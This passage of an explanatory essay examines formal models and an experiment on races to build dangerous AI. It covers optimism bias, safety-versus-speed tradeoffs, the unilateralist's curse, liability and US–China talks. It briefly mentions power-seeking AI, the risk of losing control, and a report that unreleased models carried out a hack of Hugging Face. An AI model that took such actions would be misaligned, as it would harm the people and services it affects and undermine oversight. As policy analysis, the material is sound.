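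However, a fight could kill both queens. Because of the way ants inherit their genes, full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75. If inheriting the colony is worth 1 to the younger queen, letting her sister inherit it is worth 0.75. In an even fight, she has equal chances of getting 1 or 0.75, an average of 0.875, provided that one of them survives. If x is the chance that both die, fighting is better only if

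0.875(1 − x) > 0.75,

which means that x must be below 1/7, or about 14%. An unrelated queen would gain nothing by giving way, so she would fight at any risk short of certain death for both.

In experiments, second-born queens did not fight, even when the first-born had lost one of her jaws and could not bite effectively. This fits the model, but Cronin and Monnin note that the workers or the older queen may be manipulating the younger one into giving way.

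Rivals with no such stake in each other can still penalize the reckless. In the bear example, the overconfident newcomer stayed 0.19 ahead of the others even when fighting took 0.4 from every bear. If the other bears took just 0.2 from her alone, she would fall behind. To do this, they would have to find out which bear was overconfident before a disaster killed them all.

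## Models and an experiment on racing to build AI

Researchers have built several formal models of races to build dangerous AI systems. In most of them, speed improves a developer's chance of finishing first, but carelessness may cause a disaster that hurts everyone. The developers in these models usually know the odds and judge their own abilities correctly, so the danger comes from competition alone. Small changes to the models then show how much danger a biased developer would add.

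### One optimist among two developers

Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each can work carefully or fast. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and two developers who work the same way are equally likely to win. A careful winner is safe, but a fast winner causes a disaster with probability d. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 4.

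Two careful developers expect 0.5 each. If only one is fast, it expects (1 − d) − 4d = 1 − 5d, and its careful rival expects −4d. If both are fast, each expects (1 − d)/2 − 4d. Let d be 15%, the risk of catastrophe that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns to countries that race instead of pausing. The payoffs to the developer on the left are then:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
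|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| **Fast** | 0.25 | −0.175 |

A developer that speeds up against a careful rival gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, so two accurate developers can both stay careful without a treaty or a regulator.

Now suppose one developer believes that d is only 5%. It expects a payoff of 0.75 from going fast against a careful rival, so it goes fast. The rival still knows that d is 15%, but its best reply is also to go fast, because it then expects −0.175 instead of −0.6. Staying careful would not make it safer, since the optimist would win and might cause the disaster anyway. One developer's optimism has raised the chance of disaster from zero to 15%.

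The optimist underestimates the danger but judges its own strength correctly, so its error is optimism bias. Overconfidence would not have started this race. A developer that wrongly thought it had an 80% chance of beating an equally careful rival would expect 0.8 from staying careful, and would have even less reason to speed up. A developer that underrated its chance at 20% would go fast, because it would expect 0.25 from doing so and only 0.2 from staying careful. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence leads actors into contests they would otherwise avoid. Here both developers are already in the contest, and going fast is a way to make up for weakness.

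The race can also start without any false belief about the danger. Careful work earns an accurate developer 0.25 more than fast work if its rival is careful, and 0.425 less if its rival is fast. The developer will stay careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do the same, so it may go fast if it merely suspects that its rival is an optimist.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the common comparison of AI races to the prisoner's dilemma and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In its two-developer example, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 10%, with going fast as defection. If the chance is above 10%, each developer wants to match the other. An optimist whose estimate is below 10% and a rival whose estimate is above it therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

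Whether selection would favor the fast developer depends on whom it competes with. In a large population of careful developers who meet in random pairs, a rare fast one would earn 0.25 while the others earned 0.5, so its strategy would die out. If there are only two developers and the one that does better survives, the fast one would survive, with 0.25 against the careful one's −0.6, because the disaster hurts both.

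### How much safety to give up

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of this choice.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

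A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If μ is large, the gap in capability between teams is usually too wide for one to close by abandoning its precautions. If μ is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and all teams end up taking none.

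Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, h, its chance of winning rises by h/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains hse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it h/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

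If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. A team with capability c chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but the average chance of disaster rises to two-thirds.

If every team knows every capability, the danger depends on the size of the best team's lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would, because it prefers a 30% chance of a working AI to letting its rival win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, where the second team would have to give up all safety to win. The race then has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity.

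The formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing. Learning about rivals makes the race more dangerous in the second row and less dangerous in the third, where the teams are less hostile.

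More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because a larger group is more likely to include a very capable team that can win without taking risks.

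The teams in this model make no mistakes about their own capability or about the danger, but it is easy to calculate what each mistake would do. Suppose two teams know only their own capabilities, e and μ are both 1, and one team has a capability of 0.6:

| The team's belief | Safety it chooses | Chance it wins | Chance it builds a working AI | Chance that either team causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
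| Accurate | 0.3 | 60% | 18% | 66% |
| Overconfident (thinks its capability is 0.8) | 0.4 | 40% | 16% | 63% |
| Optimistic (thinks disasters are half as likely as they are) | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 90% |

As in the two-developer example, overconfidence makes the team more careful and optimism makes it less so. Both errors make the team less likely to build a working AI, so selection based on whether the AI works would remove them. But the optimist always finishes first. If investors or imitators reward whoever is ahead before anyone knows whether the AI is safe, optimism will spread.

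### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 60% chance of winning if m is 2 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

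The danger generally grows with m, because when m is low, luck will probably decide the race and states have little reason to give up safety for a small lead. The value of m also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can relax, while those who learn that they are close will cut back on safety to get ahead. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

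Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In response, the United States rapidly built more missiles. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had taken risks because it underrated its own position, much as a weak team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The researchers chose this case, one of four main ones, to illustrate their argument, so it does not test the model.

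They also consider races in which the loser's system can also cause a disaster, for example because both states run risky tests. Each state's caution then protects it less, since its rival may cause the disaster anyway. If both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, this can lower the safety level they choose by 45%.

AI developers may find it especially hard to tell who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that current tests of them are imprecise. Governments may therefore disagree about the balance of power.

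Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Advancing the frontier may trigger a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping removes any further risk, and a firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has built.

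Suppose a firm assumes its rival will advance no further. Continuing is worthwhile if another month of development would raise the firm's profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the gain, a firm would stop immediately if its rival had stopped. If each firm can see at once what the other does, each therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, so neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain.

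Fudenberg and Koh show that this limit is where a single firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Competition can therefore lead two firms with accurate beliefs to take as much risk as one firm with this false belief, but no more.

The limit may disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops gains little if its rival continues for a long time before finding out, so it may be rational for both to continue until disaster strikes. Lack of trust can have the same effect. In one version of the model, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

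A developer who saw no danger would behave like the type that never stops. If other developers thought such developers were common enough, they would race even if none existed.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether the other firm has stopped may tempt each firm to wait for proof before stopping itself. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when news travels even faster.

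### The most reckless developer sets the pace

In the two-developer example, the accurate developer had to follow the optimist. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows that the same can happen with any number of developers if the danger depends only on the most reckless one.

His players choose how tightly to restrict a new technology. A catastrophe occurs if anyone loosens the restrictions beyond an unknown threshold. Otherwise, looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger. A player's chance of winning is proportional to x^α, where x is how loose its restrictions are and α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is 3 and there are two players, one with restrictions twice as loose as the other's will win eight times out of nine.

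A player that is stricter than the loosest player gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. Let π be the value of winning to that player, with the harm from a catastrophe set at 1. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the lowest risk at which N players can settle is

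1/[1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N − 1)απ)].

Suppose π is 0.1, so a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. With two players, the risk is 6.7% if α is 3 and 42% if α is 30. In the second case, each player expects to lose 0.39, although both could have expected to gain 0.05 by avoiding the risk entirely. The risk would fall to 7% if both players valued winning at only 0.01, but it would stay at 42% if only one did.

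Polborn's players agree on the odds but differ in how much they want to win, so the most reckless one takes more risk because it wants to win more. An overly optimistic player could have the same effect. If it thought any given level of looseness was half as dangerous as it really is, it would keep loosening until it believed the risk was 6.7%, when it was really 13.3%. The other player would see the real danger and still match that looseness.

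These are also the best outcomes the players can reach. Complete recklessness is always stable too, because if everyone else has abandoned all restrictions, no player can reduce the risk by keeping its own.

Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two players, at least when a catastrophe is worse than winning is good. With α at 30 and π at 0.1, increasing the number of players from two to ten halves the risk, to 21%. A slight advantage raises a player's chance of winning less against nine rivals than against one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for that player.

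Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite because, in their model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it rarely suffers from its own lack of precautions. In Polborn's model, a reckless player can trigger the catastrophe whether it wins or not.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competition is dangerous. In the paper's model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe.

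Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some of these situations. Polborn worked on both models, so their different results on the number of rivals come from different assumptions, not rival schools of thought. Using these results to argue for or against merging AI companies requires first showing which assumptions fit.

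### When unsafe development spreads

The developers in these models work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is successful, as in the evolutionary models of overconfidence.

In this model, the race has W steps. Developers share a small benefit, b, in each round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize, B. A safe developer pays for its precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and is s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

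Suppose the prize is close, so that it matters far more than the benefit from each round. Two safe developers then earn B/2W each per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p, so each averages (1 − p)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety may fail to spread even when this is true. A safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one, which gets the whole prize and averages (1 − p)sB/W. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, safety earns more only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

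p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe behavior spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behavior spreads even though both developers would earn more by being safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe behavior spreads and is also more profitable for both, so Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would do harm.

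That last conclusion depends on what they count as harm. At a 30% risk, two unsafe developers earn 5% more per round than two safe ones, although each has a 30% chance of losing everything. The calculation counts only the developers' earnings, which a setback can at worst reduce to zero. Han and colleagues also let setbacks affect rivals and found the same thresholds, but they still counted no losses outside the race. In the two-developer example, where a disaster costs each developer four times the prize, two careful developers do better than two fast ones at any risk above zero.

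When the prize is distant, developers depend mainly on the benefits from each round, which an unsafe developer loses whenever it is caught. Safe behavior then usually spreads, sometimes even where setbacks are so unlikely that everyone would earn more from unsafe development. In those cases, looser monitoring would raise earnings.

When more than two teams compete and the prize is close, regulation is useful over a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. To apply these results, a regulator would need to know how dangerous unsafe development is, how much time it saves and how close the prize is, but AI developers disagree about all three.

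### An experimental AI race

In an experiment reported in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. A safe move earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

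Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, which could make the winner lose all their points from the race. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a participant's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. For example, someone in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

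The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants made unsafe moves 56% of the time in both groups.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently than their original model predicted. This group played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for partners' influence on each other.

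When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people followed their opponents. If the opponent's last move was unsafe, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. People who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

Part of the first pattern may come from differences between pairs, since some pairs may have settled into a bold style of play. Among participants who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe next in the main analysis. In the preplanned model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure was only 1.3 and just missed statistical significance.

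The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. By contrast, participants whose own last move had been unsafe were estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again the further ahead they were.

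If falling behind does make people reckless, it fits both the earlier tournament experiments and the models in which weaker developers take more risks.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. "Always Safe" and "Always Unsafe" never change their move. "Conditionally Safe" starts with a safe move and then copies the opponent's last move. "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" also copies the opponent, but starts with an unsafe move.

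With only the first two strategies and a maximum risk of 60%, the race resembles the two-developer example. Against a safe opponent, a safe player expects 59 points and a player who is always unsafe expects about 49, so safe play can last. But against an unsafe opponent, a safe player expects only 5 points and an unsafe one 27, so unsafe play can last too.

Against an opponent who always plays safe, the fourth strategy makes one unsafe move, gains half a step and then plays safe until the end. In a nine-round race, its risk of a setback is under 7% and its expected score is about 103 points. "Always Safe" therefore cannot last at any of the three risk levels. When selection strongly favors successful strategies, "Always Unsafe" takes over at 10% risk, "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" at 60% and "Conditionally Safe" at 90%.

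At 90%, this version of the model predicts almost no unsafe moves, but participants made them more than half the time. The model comes closer to the data when success matters less and strategies change at random more often. The researchers chose these settings to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence that people used the four strategies.

The experiment could not test optimism bias, because the screen showed participants their exact risk in every round. It also made the risk private, meaning that a setback affected only the winner, and this changes which strategy does best. When the risk is 90%, "Conditionally Safe" does well against an unsafe opponent because its first safe move leaves it half a step behind for the rest of the race. It loses the prize but keeps about 17 points over nine rounds, while two players who are always unsafe expect about 7 each. Coming second would not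 protect it if the setback affected both players. In the two-developer example, the careful developer also comes second but still loses 4 in the disaster.

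## What follows for AI developers and states that disagree about the risk

Participants in the experiment on AI races could see their exact risk on the screen, but real developers don't know theirs, and people disagree about how large it is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If any one developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone, the most optimistic developer's estimate may matter more than the average.

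### The models' terms applied to AI

Most terms in the models of overconfidence have a rough counterpart in AI competition:

| In the models | In AI competition | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Prize (r) | Profit, military power, influence over how people use AI | Coming second may still pay well |
| Cost of a fight (c) | Money spent on racing, harm from accidents or war | Much of the harm falls on outsiders |
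| Assessment error (ε) | Mistakes about how capable a rival's systems are | Developers also misjudge their own systems |
| Confidence bias (k) | Overrating one's chance of finishing first | It has no bearing on whether the system is safe |
| Attack threshold (w) | The chance of winning at which a company or state joins the race | A developer also needs a limit on the risk of disaster |
| Audience | Investors, staff, voters | They may reward warnings as well as boasts |

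The prize is large. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and calls it "such a glittering prize" that restraint will be very difficult. Assessment errors are probably large too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI systems are. If a company struggles to measure its own systems, its rivals will probably misjudge them by more.

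In Johnson and Fowler's model, the technology's danger enters only through c, the cost of racing to each side. If the prize is worth 10 and racing costs each side 5, the benefit-cost ratio is 2 and overconfidence spreads. A 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster costing each side another 100 raises the expected cost to 15 and lowers the ratio to 0.67, just low enough for caution to win when errors follow a bell curve.

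But companies copy what has worked so far, so a disaster that hasn't happened yet doesn't affect what they copy. There is a 48% chance that seven such races in a row will pass without a disaster. Until the first one, anyone looking at the results would see a ratio of 2 and conclude that boldness works better.

The actors in the model also cannot underrate the harm, because they only compare their own strength with a rival's. An actor that claims the prize unopposed suffers no harm, whereas a developer with no rivals could still build a system it cannot control. The result therefore applies to developers who overrate their chance of finishing first. Underrating the chance of a disaster is optimism bias. It did more harm in the race models, and another kind of selection can favor it.

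### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but they estimate the step's value separately and make mistakes. A harmful step will happen if even one member mistakenly thinks it isn't harmful. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

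Suppose that successfully building an advanced AI system would be worth 1 to the world and a disaster would be worth −3. Building is then worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 25%. Suppose the true risk is 35%, so the expected value of building is 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4. Suppose also that developers' estimates of the risk are correct on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

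A developer goes ahead only if its estimate is at least 10 points too low, which happens 16% of the time. If p is that probability and there are N developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The developers who go ahead put the risk at about 20% on average. An observer who studied only them would conclude that AI developers are optimists, although the group as a whole is unbiased. The same is true in the example of generals who attacked only when they overestimated their chances. Real optimism bias would make the problem worse. If everyone's risk estimates were 5 percentage points too low on average, at least one of five developers would go ahead 84% of the time.

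The formula assumes that developers make independent mistakes, but they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the figure for five unbiased developers would fall from 58% to 41%. If they shared all their errors, it would be 16%, the same as for one developer.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one of their historical examples, which concerns an arms race, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that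 he had overestimated the German threat.

Unilateral action has also done much good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that the historical record does not support their case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, but answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The objection is weaker still for AI, because history is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody would survive.

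### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Evolution by small advantages needs many actors and many rounds, but the race to build advanced AI has few of either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But progress depends heavily on computing power, as Pachocki explains, so few of these programs can compete for the lead. With so few competing, luck and one founder's character can outweigh any systematic advantage. A small advantage also takes several generations to show, and the race may be over by then.

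The unilateralist's curse can arise in a single round with only two developers, so it is a better explanation than evolution for why an optimist might build a dangerous system first.

Other differences have mixed effects. A disaster would hurt careful developers as well as reckless ones, so it would do little to remove the reckless from the competition. But unlike a bear at a fishing spot, developers can look ahead. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". In the same essay he says that no lab has made enough progress on safety to keep going at full speed for much longer, and that accelerating research is not necessarily what researchers should do collectively. This looks like risk-taking under competitive pressure, with no sign of a false belief that the work is safe.

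Most of the models leave out governments, which can change the payoffs during the race but also compete with each other. Bostrom and colleagues note that if each country decides under its own laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to permit the project.

### Who rewards optimism about AI risk?

Selection would favor optimism about AI risk only if optimists gained money, staff or power because of their optimism. There is little evidence on this, and some of it suggests the opposite.

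Investors have not shunned Anthropic, although it warns about its own technology. The company was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, when it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics accuse it of "doom marketing", or advertising how powerful its products are by calling them dangerous. If they are right, investors may take the warnings as a sign that the products are powerful. One company is too little evidence to show how investors respond to warnings, especially as Anthropic kept building while it warned. A better test would compare how easily similar companies raise money after they publish high or low estimates of the risk.

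Founders probably select themselves to some extent, since someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to start a company to build it. But founders may also think the risk is high and believe they would handle it better than others, which would be closer to overconfidence. The experiments on market entry suggest that some entrants overrate their skill, but those experiments did not measure anyone's view of a shared danger.

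Disagreement inside companies is better documented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees at leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

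One would expect this if companies promoted optimists. But executives may instead have more to lose from a delay, or may weigh the same risks differently. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Many pessimists still work at these companies, so selection among staff has been weak or has not had long to operate.

Voters do not seem to demand optimism either. Bloomberg describes them as alarmed, and there appears to be no direct evidence that they reward politicians for playing down the danger of AI.

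A company's poor preparation for AI risk does not show what it believes about that risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a summer 2025 index in which none of seven AI companies scored above a D for planning against existential risks, or risks of permanent harm to humanity. They list competitive pressure and willingness to accept known risks for profit as separate causes of danger. Either could explain a D, as could managers' belief that the risk is negligible.

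### Is anyone forced to race?

One argument for racing is that a developer or country that slows down will hand the lead to someone less careful. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. Pachocki adds that the world will need powerful, trustworthy AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. He considers this the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

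A government could accept a large risk of disaster to prevent a rival's victory without believing anything false. Suppose racing guarantees victory but carries some risk of disaster, while holding back guarantees that a rival wins safely. An official who thinks the rival's victory would be one-fifth as bad as a disaster should race if the risk is below 20%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

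The calculation leaves out the rival's response. In the example with two developers and a 15% risk, each does best to stay careful as long as the other does. A developer has to race only if its rival is racing anyway or can't be trusted not to.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not clearly appear to be racing. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on exporting advanced chips. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom may believe it. If Americans act on the story, however, China may feel compelled to start racing, which would make the story true. Each country sees the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS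 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

A government could hide a serious program, so its public behavior cannot prove that it is not racing. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. Their argument also concerns states, and competition between American companies would continue even if everyone agreed that China was not racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that whoever is ahead has room to be careful. In 2024 he urged the United States to build a large lead so that it could use some of it to work on safety. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though in that model a small lead adds little safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest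 in using a lead to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

There are some signs that leading companies will accept delays. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even when it costs money, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed Amodei's call to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

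These are mostly promises, and a company that delays a release may still be racing. An unreleased model can also do harm. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Pressure between companies is easier to document than a race between states, because people inside the companies describe it. The companies' delays show that they can give up at least some speed despite this pressure.

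### Lower stakes and liability

If the gain from building first were smaller, fewer people would think it worth the risk. In the example of the curse, halving the value of success from 1 to 0.5 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 25% to 14%, and the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead falls from 58% to 9%. Governments could lower the stakes by sharing the benefits of AI or by assuring rivals that the winner will not dominate them. The assurance would have to persuade the most eager competitor, because in Polborn's model the player who most wants to win determines how fast everyone moves.

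Liability changes how much of the loss a developer bears. If a developer keeps the whole gain of 1 but would bear only a third of the loss from a disaster, it will accept any risk up to 50%, and each developer in the example goes ahead 93% of the time. Making developers pay for all the harm would bring the limit back to 25%.

Liability does less to restrain a developer that thinks a disaster is unlikely. A developer that puts the risk at 10% will go ahead unless it expects to lose at least nine times as much in a disaster as it would gain from success. But no company can pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to make it pay.

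A penalty for dangerous conduct avoids both problems because it applies whether or not a disaster occurs, and whatever the developer believes about the risk. In the two-developer race, a fine of 0.3 that was certain to be imposed would cut the optimist's expected payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 0.75 to 0.45. The optimist would then stay careful, for a payoff of 0.5, even though it still thought the danger was small.

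### Joint limits

The enforcement an agreement needs depends on how far the parties disagree about the risk. In the two-developer race, a developer that puts the risk of fast work above 10% wants to be careful if its rival is, so it mainly needs assurance that its rival will be careful. A developer that puts the risk below 10% would rather break the agreement, so it needs an incentive to comply.

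The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. Anthropic said it would support a slowdown only if other developers agreed to it and there were a way to enforce it. OpenAI has called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Constantin reports that Amodei also wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate.

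A pause in AI development would have a precedent in biology. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work. An AI pause would have to hold in an industry that expects trillions of dollars a year.

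The United States and China have begun talks but have not agreed on such a limit. In September 2026, President Xi urged AI safeguards at a White House summit while President Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue at about the same time. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so it does not stop either country from racing to build more powerful systems.

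The curse also applies in reverse to a treaty that needs everyone's consent, because one state can block it by mistake. If each of five states independently has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile treaty, there is a 58% chance that at least one will reject it. A treaty that takes effect once most of the leading states have joined avoids this problem, but leaves the others free to continue.

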